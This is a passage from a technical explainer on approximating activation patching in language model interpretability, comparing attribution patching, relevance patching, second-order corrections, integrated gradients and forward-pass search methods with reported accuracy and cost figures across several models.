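Softening the softmax made little difference on average. It helped the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on most datasets, but often made results slightly worse for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Self-repair may matter more for scoring heads than for scoring tokens, but this test provides little evidence that it was the main problem with ordinary gradients. GIM did well on a benchmark for finding circuits, but that result also reflects all three changes together.

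### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, introduced in *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), changes the backward pass more broadly. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods from 2015 onwards that pass a network's output back through its layers as credit. These methods use rules that aim to keep the total credit the same in every layer. Relevance patching multiplies the change in an activation by a coefficient from these rules rather than by the gradient. It needs no more passes than attribution patching.

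In practice, the rules amount to ordinary backpropagation with certain quantities held constant:

| Operation | What the rule holds constant |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | The scale |
| Activation function of a neuron | The factor that multiplies the input |
| Attention | The attention weights |
| Product of two factors in an MLP | Half of the product |
| Multiplication by a weight matrix | Nothing |

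The rule for activation functions addresses a kind of saturation in MLPs. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, which multiplies the input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1. At $x=-0.75$, GELU is almost at its minimum, so its slope is close to zero. If a replacement moves the input to 1, the neuron's output rises by 1.01, but the gradient predicts almost no change. The rule instead holds $\Phi(-0.75)=0.23$ constant, which gives an estimate of 1.75 × 0.23 = 0.40. This is still too low, but it is no longer close to zero.

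Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. The table gives the Pearson correlations with the exact effects, with attribution patching first and relevance patching second:

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
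| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

The gains were largest for MLP outputs, where the correlation in GPT-2 Large rose from almost zero (0.006) to 0.956. For attention outputs, attribution patching was already accurate in most models, and relevance patching improved the correlation by only 0.005 to 0.032 in five of the eight. Relevance patching was slightly worse than attribution patching in GPT-2 Small and much better in GPT-2 Large. The estimates for Qwen2-7B remained mediocre even with the new rules.

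Although the published list of rules includes constant attention weights, Jafari and colleagues did not apply that rule in any of these experiments. The GPT-2 and Pythia models also have no products of two factors in their MLPs, so the improvements in those models came only from the rules for normalisation and activation functions. Much of attribution patching's error therefore came from outside the softmax, and the correlations are not evidence for or against holding attention weights constant.

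In GPT-2 Small, relevance patching estimated the first MLP's effects much more accurately than attribution patching did. Nanda had already found that ordinary gradients gave poor estimates for this layer, which alone could explain much of attribution patching's low score. The score is a Pearson correlation, which ignores the overall scale of the estimates, so a method could score close to 1 even if all its estimates were half the true effects.

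Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) held the attention weights constant in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They used relevance patching to find the MLP neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a verb form to match its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". Keeping about 200 neurons and replacing the others with averages preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right form. Relevance patching did better than integrated gradients in almost all their comparisons and needed one backward pass instead of ten. But the counterfactual prompts changed only whether a noun was singular or plural, not its position. The model may therefore have attended to the same tokens in both cases, which would make this an easy test for a method that ignores changes in attention.

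### What is lost when attention weights are constant

Holding the attention weights constant stops gradients from passing through the softmax, so saturation and self-repair no longer affect the backward pass. It also removes the pattern route, as in DePass, so the S-inhibition and duplicate-token heads would get no credit for shifting the name movers' attention away from "Bob". The estimate for a name mover's own output would still include its change in attention, because the two forward passes already capture that change. A method with this rule could therefore find the heads that write the answer but miss most of the heads that determine what they write.

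*DifFRACT* (2026) has the same limitation when it traces features in FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. Its graphs show what information moves through attention, but not why the model attends where it does, which the paper describes as a separate and harder problem.

How much this matters depends on the model and the task. Treating the attention weights as constant would be a reasonable approximation for whole-state patching in the small models that Tanyel and Ayvaz studied, where freezing the weights reduced the total effect only slightly. The same approximation would hide the mechanism in Wu and colleagues' looped language model, where nearly the whole effect passed through the attention weights.

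Other methods keep the pattern route and modify it. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, compare several of them, including a version of relevance patching without the attention rule, which they call RelP+QK. The methods differ in how they pass credit back through a head:

| Method | Weights and values | Softmax | Queries and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Gradient | Gradient | Gradient |
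| RelP with attention rule | Weights constant | No credit | No credit |
| RelP+QK | Gradient | Gradient | Gradient |
| AttnLRP | Halved | Gradient | Halved |
| GIM | Halved | Gradient at temperature 2 | Halved |

RelP+QK differs from attribution patching only in how it treats normalisation and MLPs. Without the attention rule, the total credit is no longer the same in every layer. This matters little for estimating the effect of a replacement, because the effects of components in different layers overlap and needn't add up to a fixed total.

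Running relevance patching both with and without the attention rule takes one extra backward pass. The difference between a component's two scores estimates the part of its effect that depends on at least one later change in attention. A large difference would be a good reason to patch that component exactly, but a small one could just mean that the softmax was saturated.

The choice of method can change which components look important. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) scored the heads and MLPs of language models on six tasks with both relevance patching and a form of integrated gradients. The two methods' scores for the same prompt had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.36. When they built a circuit for each task from the components that most often ranked in the top 10%, the circuits from the two methods shared 23% of their combined components. Circuits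 for different tasks shared 56% when integrated gradients was used for both. The comparison doesn't show which method was closer to exact patching, but it does mean that a component's high score under one method is weak evidence that it would score high under the other.

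## How large is the error from the later layers, and can it be corrected?

AtP*'s query-key correction doesn't improve estimates for a head's output, which depend entirely on treating the later layers as linear. This approximation fails badly when the later layers nearly cancel a head's direct effect, or when the metric's slope changes a lot between the clean and counterfactual activations.

### Effects that nearly cancel

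With self-repair, a node's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs. Suppose replacing a head's output directly lowers the metric by 2, and the later layers' response raises it by 1.8, for a total effect of −0.2. If the gradient overestimates that response by 10%, the estimated rise is 1.98 and the estimated total is −0.02, a tenth of its true size.

Kramár and colleagues found neurons in Pythia-12B that attribution patching ranked far too low, apparently for this reason. Their remedy, GradDrop, is the layer-dropping step of AtP*. It runs one backward pass for each layer $\ell$, and in that pass it sets the gradient through the layer's output to zero. The resulting estimate $\hat I_\ell(n)$ describes what would happen if that layer didn't respond to the patch. With $L$ layers, the node's score on one prompt pair is

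$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big|.$$

The sum has only $L-1$ useful terms, because dropping the node's own layer gives zero. In the example, suppose the model has 36 layers and a single later layer provides all the compensation. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of −2, and dropping any of the 34 remaining layers gives −0.02. The score is (2 + 34 × 0.02)/35, or 0.077. This is well below the true 0.2 but almost four times the original estimate, so the head moves up the ranking. Because the score uses absolute values, it no longer shows whether the head helped or hurt.

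Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation was the cause by dividing the size of each node's direct effect by the size of its total effect. For the three worst neuron errors that GradDrop repaired in the Barcelona test, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among nodes that had any direct effect. Cancellation fits the first two neurons, but the third has no direct effect to cancel, so its low estimate must have another cause, perhaps opposing routes through later layers.

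GradDrop needs $L$ extra backward passes for each prompt pair, or $(L+1)/2$ if the program reuses intermediate results. For 36 layers, that is equivalent to 37 to 72 forward passes, while the rest of AtP* takes fewer than six. Cancellation also depends on the prompts, so averaging over many pairs reduces GradDrop's benefit. Kramár and colleagues recommend GradDrop for single prompt pairs, and ordinary attribution patching for neurons when many pairs are available.

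### The curvature term

GradDrop makes hidden nodes easier to find, but it doesn't measure how wrong an estimate is. Zhang and Wang, in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, do this with a second-order Taylor expansion. Let $\delta = n^{\text{cf}}-n$ be the change in the activation, and let $f(t)$ be the metric after the activation has moved a fraction $t$ of the way. The exact effect is

$$f(1)-f(0) = \underbrace{\delta^{\top}\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}}_{\text{attribution patching}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta}_{\text{curvature}} + \Phi.$$

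The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives with respect to the activation, so it includes the responses of all later layers. The remainder $\Phi$ is at most proportional to the cube of the length of $\delta$. Halving $\delta$ divides the curvature term by four and the bound on $\Phi$ by eight.

If $f(t) = 3t - 2t^2$, the slope at the start is 3, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 3, but the true effect is 1. The second derivative is −4, which gives a curvature term of −2 and a corrected estimate of 3 − 2 = 1. The correction is exact because this function has no cubic term.

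Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term to judge the original estimate. Their reliability score is

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat I|},$$

which is 4/(2 × 3) = 0.67 in the example. Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. At a score of 1, the curvature term is as large as the estimate itself and could cancel or double it. Nodes with nearly cancelling effects tend to have high scores, because their estimates are close to zero.

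The correction can be computed without the whole Hessian. One backward pass gives the gradient $g$, and the program records this calculation so that it can be differentiated too. Differentiating the scalar $g^{\top}\delta$ with respect to the activation gives the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$. The dot product of $\delta$ with this vector is $\delta^{\top}H\delta$.

For instance, suppose the metric is the product $n_1n_2$, and the activation changes from (2, 1) to (1, 4). The metric rises from 2 to 4, so the true effect is 2. The gradient is $(n_2, n_1)$, or (1, 2), and the change is (−1, 3), so attribution patching estimates −1 + 6 = 5. Differentiating $g^{\top}\delta = -n_2 + 3n_1$ gives $H\delta$ = (3, −1). Its dot product with $\delta$ is −6, and adding half of that to the estimate gives 5 − 3 = 2, which matches the true effect. The −3 is the interaction between the two changes, like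 the one that arises when attention weights and values change together.

The correction requires a second backward pass, which is slower than the first because of the stored record. For Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang measured 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching.

### Taking smaller steps

A single correction can also make an estimate worse. The function $f(t) = 3t - 6t^2 + 4t^3$ rises quickly, levels off and rises again between $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, for a total effect of 1. Its initial slope gives an estimate of 3, which is off by 2. Adding the curvature term of −6 changes the estimate to −3, which is off by 4.

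The multi-step version splits the change into $K$ equal steps, makes a second-order estimate from the start of each step, and adds the estimates. For this function, the total is 0 with two steps, 0.84 with five and 0.96 with ten, so the error is $4/K^2$. In general, the upper bound on the error falls at the same rate, as long as the Hessian changes smoothly along the path. Each step takes one forward pass and two backward passes.

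Integrated gradients along the patch avoid second derivatives. This method averages ordinary gradients at $S$ points between the two activations:

$$\hat I_{\text{IG}}(n) = \delta^{\top}\,\frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n+t_k\delta}.$$

The effect of the patch is exactly the average slope over the whole path multiplied by the change, so with enough points the estimate should converge to the result of activation patching. Each point takes one forward and one backward pass. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses ten steps for sparse autoencoder features, with zero in place of the counterfactual activation.

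When there are few points, their position affects the estimate more. *SAGE* (2024) gives a version with points at $t_k = k/S$, which include the counterfactual end but not the clean one. With ten points, it estimates the effect for $3t-2t^2$ as 0.8. Placing each point in the middle of its step gives the true effect, which is 1.

The flat softmax is a harder case. Suppose a patch to an S-inhibition head causes the change in the earlier example, where a name mover's score difference fell from 6 to −2. The methods predict these falls in the weight on "Alice":

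| Method | Backward passes | Predicted fall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attribution patching | 1 | 0.02 |
| One second-order step | 2 | 0.10 |
| Five second-order steps | 10 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, five midpoints | 5 | 0.89 |
| Exact patching | 0 | 0.88 |

One second-order step hardly helps, because the second derivative is also tiny where the softmax is flat. The reliability score, however, is about 4, which correctly indicates that the first estimate is poor. The multi-step methods succeed because they also use slopes from the steep part of the softmax.

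### Errors for the most important heads

Zhang and Wang tested these methods on attention heads in models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the indirect object task, the counterfactual prompt swapped the names. In the factual question and year-range completion tasks, it replaced one token with a random one, which is a much less careful match. The metric was the log probability of the right token, so the final softmax also added some curvature.

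For each test, they took the five heads with the largest exact effects, averaged the absolute errors of their estimates, and divided by the range of the exact effects. These are nine of the 14 combinations of model and task, with errors in percent:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
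| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
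| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |

One step reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations but more than doubled it for indirect objects in Pythia-410M. Zhang and Wang attribute the increase to activation changes too large for a second-order approximation, as in the cubic example. Five steps brought this error below its original level.

The main text of their paper reports that one step reduces the top-five error for attention heads by 72% to 90%, which doesn't match these results. The error fell by 34% for indirect objects in GPT-2, and by 4% to 92% across the 13 combinations that improved. An appendix gives 72% to 90% as the median improvement over all heads. In GPT-2, for example, the median error fell from 5.1% to 1.3%. Most heads have small effects, so the median is a poor measure of the error for the few that matter most.

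The correction can still make a difference for an important head. In GPT-2, head 4.11 had the seventh-largest exact effect on the indirect-object task, at 0.765. (Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, but in the published circuit it attends to the previous token.) Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. One second-order step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The estimated top 20 then contained all 20 heads with the largest exact effects, up from 19. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) across all 144 heads hardly changed, going from 0.568 to 0.567.

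### Errors that more steps don't remove

In the factual results, integrated gradients had an error of 40.57% in Gemma-2-2B and 63.91% in Pythia-410M. These errors are puzzling because the method should converge to the exact effect, and Zhang and Wang treat it as the limit of achievable accuracy.

The available evidence suggests that such errors don't come from using too few points. For indirect objects in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.26% with ten points and 18.47% with 35. The five-step correction is a different calculation, and its error was within 0.5 percentage points of the error for integrated gradients on all three factual tests that used both methods.

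This agreement suggests that both methods converged, but not to the measured effect. The gap may come from a mismatch between the experiments, for example if the exact patch and the estimate covered different token positions. Zhang and Wang do not explain it. The large errors on the factual task are therefore weak evidence about curvature in the later layers. The indirect-object results for GPT-2, Qwen and Llama are more convincing, because the error there fell to around 3%.

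The Pythia results also undermine the claim that the second-order method is more efficient than integrated gradients. Zhang and Wang report that five second-order steps, which take ten backward passes, had a lower error than integrated gradients with 35 passes. But integrated gradients with ten points had a lower error than either, although the difference from the five-step method was not statistically significant.

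### Do later layers cause most of the error?

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of attribution patching's error comes from later layers and not from a nonlinearity at the patched component. For a head's output, this is true by construction, because they replaced each head's weighted sum of values after the head's own softmax and just before the output matrix. They did not patch queries or keys, so their tests don't measure the errors at that softmax, which AtP*'s query-key correction addresses.

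For MLP neurons, their own results point the other way. These are the median errors for different parts of Pythia-410M, in percent:

| Patched activation | Attribution patching | One second-order step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Head output | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 35.2 | 11.7 |
| Neuron, after its activation function | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Whole residual stream at a token | 45.4 | 13.6 |

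Replacing a neuron's input has the same effect on later layers as replacing its output with the matching value. But the error falls from 35.2% to 4.3% when the estimate starts from the output, after the activation function. In Pythia-2.8B, it falls from 35.4% to 6.2%. Most of the error for a neuron's input therefore comes from the neuron itself, and starting from the output avoids that error without second derivatives.

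Zhang and Wang base their conclusion partly on a comparison between the metric's second derivative with respect to a neuron's input and the second derivative of the activation function alone. The first was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated. But they are comparable only after the second is multiplied by the metric's sensitivity to the neuron's output, and the paper's formula omits this factor. The omission could also explain why corrections based on the activation function alone had errors above 750%.

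The error also depends on the size of the change. Replacing the whole residual stream at a token produced the largest errors in the table. Single sparse autoencoder features are much smaller pieces of the same stream. For about 2,500 features in each of two GPT-2 layers, the correlation between attribution patching and exact effects was already at least 0.9996.

### Flagging unreliable estimates

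Zhang and Wang tested the reliability score on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. They counted an estimate as bad if its relative error was above 50%. The area under the curve was 0.70, which means a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time.

At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, compared with about 3% of those below the threshold. Estimates below the threshold are therefore probably sound, and flagged ones are worth checking, though most of them are sound too.

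Many of the mistakes seem to involve very small effects, for which relative error is unstable. When Zhang and Wang divided components into four groups by the size of their true effects, the area under the curve was above 0.97 in every group except the one with the smallest effects.

They also tried correcting only the flagged heads. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation. Results in an appendix were weaker at a threshold of 0.3. Correcting only the flagged heads lowered the median error by 10% in Pythia-410M, 24% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30% in Gemma-2-2B, while correcting every head lowered it by 72% to 90%. Part of this gap is expected, because a typical head has a low score and keeps its original estimate.

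Scoring heads to choose which ones to correct probably saves little computation, because the score contains $\delta^{\top}H\delta$, which takes the same Hessian-vector product to compute as the correction. Once a researcher has scored every head, correcting all of them by one step takes almost no extra computation. The scores could still help to decide which heads should get several steps or an exact patch.

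### Correcting a head or patching it

Correcting the estimate for a single head with a second-order term takes about as much computation as five forward passes, and some error remains. An exact patch takes one forward pass. Integrated gradients take even more computation than the second-order correction. With ten points per head, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and Zhang and Wang estimate that a whole task would take 25 days on one GPU. Patching every head exactly takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, which they had to do anyway to measure the errors.

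These corrections can save computation only if many heads share the same passes. Zhang and Wang describe a version that computes one Hessian-vector product for all heads together and then takes each head's share. However, each share also includes that head's interactions with all the other heads.

If the two numbers in the earlier metric $n_1n_2$ are instead the outputs of different heads, replacing only the first lowers the metric by 1, which attribution patching estimates exactly. The shared product assigns half of the interaction of −3 to each head, which changes the first estimate from −1 to −2.5 and the second from 6 to 4.5. The new estimates add up to 2, the effect of replacing both heads, but neither equals the effect of replacing that head alone.

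Such interactions can be much larger than a head's own curvature. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) compared the two in Qwen3-8B on the indirect-object task. They combined each head's interactions by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The median ratio of interactions to curvature was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77.2 among all 1,152. A single shared product would therefore correct individual heads poorly in this model.

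They also timed separate corrections for Gemma-2-9B's MLP neurons, of which each layer has 14,336. Correcting 256 neurons with four or five second-order steps took 131 to 170 seconds per layer. Four-point integrated gradients were about as accurate and took about 73 seconds. Patching all 14,336 neurons exactly took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task.

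## How should a limited number of exact measurements be spent?

Patching one head exactly takes one forward pass, while attribution patching estimates the effects of all heads with about as much compute as four forward passes. A researcher can therefore use the estimates to decide which heads to patch. One exact test is enough to show that a head with a high estimate has no real effect, but a researcher who tests only heads with high estimates will miss important heads with low ones.

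### Ranking, then verifying

Kramár and colleagues rank all nodes by the absolute value of their estimated effects, then patch them exactly, one at a time, starting from the top, a step they call verification. To compare ranking methods, they count the forward passes needed to compute the estimates and verify the $K$ nodes with the largest true effects. This count is always at least $K$, because each of those nodes needs its own test.

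Suppose attribution patching ranks the three most important nodes 1st, 2nd and 40th. Verifying the top two takes 4 + 2 = 6 passes, and verifying all three takes 4 + 40 = 44. If the third node were ranked 40,000th, verifying all three would take 40,004. Each unimportant node ranked too high adds one pass, but a single badly underestimated node can account for nearly all the passes. Kramár and colleagues therefore also report the number of passes needed to find 90% of the top nodes.

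This metric requires the true effects of all nodes, so it is useful for testing methods but not for deciding when to stop a real search. Someone who has verified 500 nodes doesn't know whether an important one is still further down the list.

### What ranking saves

Take a model with 1,024 heads and a pair of 200-token prompts. If each head's output at each token is a separate node, there are 204,800 nodes:

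| Procedure | Forward passes |
|---|---:|
| Patch every head at every token | 204,800 |
| Patch every head at all tokens together | 1,024 |
| The same, then patch the top 20 heads at each token | 5,024 |
| Attribution patching, then 500 exact tests | 504 |

Ranking with gradients takes about 400 times less computation than patching every node. At 20 forward passes per second, it takes 25 seconds instead of 2.8 hours for one prompt pair, and 42 minutes instead of 12 days for 100 pairs.

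The exhaustive search is often smaller than this. If the two prompts share their first 149 tokens, only the nodes at the remaining 51 tokens need testing, which is 52,224 nodes. Patching whole heads before individual tokens saves more measurements, but it can miss a head that raises the metric at one token and lowers it by the same amount at another.

Gradients hardly help with whole heads. The gradient estimates and 500 tests take about half as much compute as testing all 1,024 heads, which would measure every head's effect. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) tested all 1,024 heads of a small transformer on nine tasks. The model was trained to predict steps in formal proofs. They compared the results with the ten heads per task they had selected using a different score, from their circuit-extraction method. In the version of the model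 with ordinary dense weights, only 32 of the 90 selections were among the 100 heads with the largest patching effects for the task. Random selection would give about 9, so the score was informative but a poor substitute for patching.

### Searching without gradients

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with several searches that use only forward passes. The simplest search tests nodes in random order. With 204,800 nodes, it takes 102,400 tests on average to reach a given node.

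The other searches patch many nodes at once. They assume additivity, meaning the effect of patching a set of nodes is roughly the sum of the effects of patching each one alone.

**Random subsets.** Each subset $\eta$ includes every node with a small probability $p$. A node's estimate is the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't:

$$\hat I(n) = \text{mean}\big(I(\eta)\mid n\in\eta\big) - \text{mean}\big(I(\eta)\mid n\notin\eta\big).$$

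Every forward pass provides some information about every node. If effects are additive, the estimate is correct on average. If pairs of nodes interact, with an extra effect $\sigma_{nn'}$ when both are patched, its expected value is

$$I(n) + p\sum_{n'\neq n}\sigma_{nn'}.$$

For a node whose interactions add up to −5, the error is −0.05 when $p$ is 1% and −0.15 when $p$ is 3%. A smaller $p$ reduces this error, but each node then appears in fewer subsets and its estimate is noisier. Kramár and colleagues used 1% and 3% because larger values consistently performed worse.

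A fixed-block search divides the nodes randomly into blocks, patches each block as a whole, and then tests individual nodes, starting with those in the block that had the largest effect. With blocks of 250 nodes, the search in the example needs 820 passes to test the blocks, plus 250 for each block whose nodes it tests individually.

A **hierarchical block search** repeatedly splits the most promising block into three smaller ones. If only one of the 204,800 nodes had any effect, 12 levels of splitting would find it in about 36 passes. But if a block contains one node with an effect of +1 and another with −1, the block as a whole has no effect, and both block searches examine its nodes last.

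*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence about where additivity fails. It masked random sets of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while the LLM answered exam questions, and fitted a model that includes interactions between heads. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers. By accounting for interactions, it could also remove more heads than with a purely additive model. However, its general procedure masks about half of all components at a time, so interactions should matter much more there than in subsets of 1% to 3%.

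Information about interactions is useful for predicting what happens when many components are removed together. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) studied an image classifier with 22,720 filters. For each image, they removed 100,000 random sets, each containing 5% of the filters, and used linear regression to give every filter a score. The sums of these scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the effects of removing new random sets, compared with only 0.34 for sums of exactly measured individual effects.

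The individual measurements correctly gave the effect of removing each filter from an otherwise intact model, while the regression scores estimate its average effect when about 1,100 others are missing too. Collecting the regression data took more than four times as many runs as testing every filter once, though Shah and colleagues found that the scores still outperformed the alternatives with between a half and a fifth of the data.

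### Results on Pythia models

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues compared these searches on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The nodes they searched were either individual MLP neurons or each attention head's query, key, value and output at each token. Attribution patching found the important nodes with much less computation than any of the searches without gradients.

On single prompt pairs, such as the one about Barcelona and Beijing, the extra backward passes in the improved method, AtP*, were a disadvantage when no nodes were badly underestimated. When the target was to find 90% of the top nodes, the few that AtP* still missed mattered little.

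Carefully matched prompts might make the task easy, so Kramár and colleagues also tested attribution patching on two unrelated fragments of text, one about a festival and one about rules and regulations. It was only somewhat less effective on this pair. This is only one example, but it suggests that the method doesn't depend on closely matched prompts.

Attribution patching, especially with the query-key correction, also did well at finding nodes with large average effects across 120 indirect-object prompt pairs and across 100 pairs that tested the choice between "a" and "an". Random subsets suit this setting better than block searches because each run can use a different prompt pair, while a block search has to test its blocks on every pair. Trying each node on one pair first, then fully testing those with the largest effects, can also improve random-order testing.

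These results come from one old family of models and cover only patches into the clean run. On the indirect-object pairs, AtP* ranked nodes noticeably less well when clean activations were inserted into the counterfactual run instead. Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation for this. They trust gradients less for whole layers, where they recommend exact patching. If that takes too much compute, they recommend patching fixed blocks for a single prompt pair and random subsets for many pairs.

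### Bounding the largest missed effect

Random subsets can also show how large an effect the ranking might have missed. Kramár and colleagues set aside the 1,024 nodes that AtP* ranked highest, patched random subsets of the rest, and calculated an upper limit for each remaining node's effect:

$$\theta_n = |\hat I(n)| + t\cdot\text{SE}_n.$$

$\text{SE}_n$ is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling noise in the estimate, and $t$ depends on the desired confidence. The largest $\theta_n$ is the bound for all the remaining nodes.

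Suppose the average effect is 1.30 for subsets that contain a node and 1.25 for subsets that don't. The node's estimated effect is the difference, 0.05. With a standard error of 0.02 and 99% confidence, $t$ is about 2.4, so the node's upper limit is 0.05 + 2.4 × 0.02, or about 0.10.

The overall bound is wrong only if it lies below the largest true effect, which requires the limit for the node with that effect to be too low. The chance of this is at most 1% however many nodes are tested, even 200,000 at once.

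The bound gets looser as the number of nodes grows. Even if none of 200,000 nodes had any effect, noise would push the largest estimate to about 4.6 standard errors, or 0.09, and the bound would be about 0.14. Halving the bound would take four times as many runs.

This can take many runs for a single prompt pair. If the effects of the subsets typically vary by 0.2 and each subset contains 1% of the nodes, a standard error of 0.02 requires each node to appear in 100 subsets, which takes 10,000 runs. That is 20 times the compute of the gradient estimates and 500 exact tests combined. With 100 prompt pairs, 10,000 runs amount to only 100 per pair, although differences between the pairs add noise.

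In Kramár and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-12B, the test found the largest missed effect fairly early on a single prompt pair. On a set of prompt pairs where the ranking had missed nothing large, the bound on missed effects kept falling as they added runs. The test assumes that effects are additive and that noise is roughly normal. It covers only the effects of single nodes, so a low bound doesn't rule out an important pair of redundant nodes.

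### Correcting effects without measuring them

Verification improves only the estimates that it replaces. An exact test also reveals the error of the gradient estimate, and other nodes may have similar errors. Zhang and colleagues, who also timed the second-order corrections in Gemma-2-9B, use this in GUIDED-AP, a method published in October 2026. For a single prompt and one MLP layer, it spends 256 exact tests as follows:

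1. It computes the gradient estimates for all neurons in the layer and divides the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates.
2. It tests eight neurons from each group exactly and records each error, the exact effect minus the estimate.
3. It tests the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates.
4. It adds the median error from the second step to the estimate of every untested neuron.

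If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.60, their median is 0.03 and their mean is 0.14. Correcting the other estimates by the mean would make most of them worse. The method works when most errors have the same sign. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of a layer's errors had the same sign in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task.

The sample also has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead calculated the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error on two of the three Gemma tasks was almost twice as large as with no shift.

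They compared GUIDED-AP with spending the same running time on testing the largest estimates. Averaged over 100 prompts per task, it lowered the mean absolute error by 17% for indirect objects, 26% for factual questions and 20% for subject-verb agreement. A smaller comparison with 30 prompts per task gives the total error as a percentage of the total size of the effects:

| Method | Indirect object | Factual | Agreement |
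|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47 | 1.83 | 1.40 |
| With exact tests of the largest estimates | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.91 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.72 |

The reductions in the table differ somewhat from the main results because the percentages give every prompt equal weight.

Attribution patching was already accurate for these neurons, and both ways of allocating the exact tests found nearly all of the ten largest effects. The correction mainly improves the estimates of the many small effects, so it is more useful for measuring a whole layer than for finding its most important neurons.

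The effects are small enough for rounding to matter. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same estimates against effects computed with higher-precision final logits, the gains fell to 10–23%. The gains returned to 16–25% when the exact tests also used the higher precision, so rounding alone does not explain the shared errors.

How much time the method saves depends on the accuracy required. To bring the average error below 1% on the indirect-object task, GUIDED-AP needed 2.1 seconds per layer and ordinary verification needed 16.4. For subject-verb agreement, testing 32 neurons was enough and took 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.3 for GUIDED-AP. On the factual task, GUIDED-AP did not get the error below 1% with 256 tests.

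### Errors that recur across prompts

A head's estimate can also be wrong in a similar way on many prompts. Zhang and colleagues used this similarity to learn an error profile for each head in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model and task, they ran 1,600 exact tests on 50 prompts, choosing the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt.

The size of the past errors determines which heads to test on new prompts, while their average, including the sign, corrects the estimate of a head's average effect. A head whose error is +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the others needs no correction to its average, but it is a good candidate for exact tests. (The reliability score from *When Attribution Patching Lies* could also pick candidates, but calculating it for one head costs more than patching that head.)

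On factual questions, correcting the averages lowered the error in the heads' estimated average effects by 75% in Qwen3 and 79% in Qwen2.5, even though Zhang and colleagues had tested only 13% to 18% of the heads and ran no exact tests on the new prompts. Using the 1,600 measured effects directly as averages gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using them to correct the gradient estimates.

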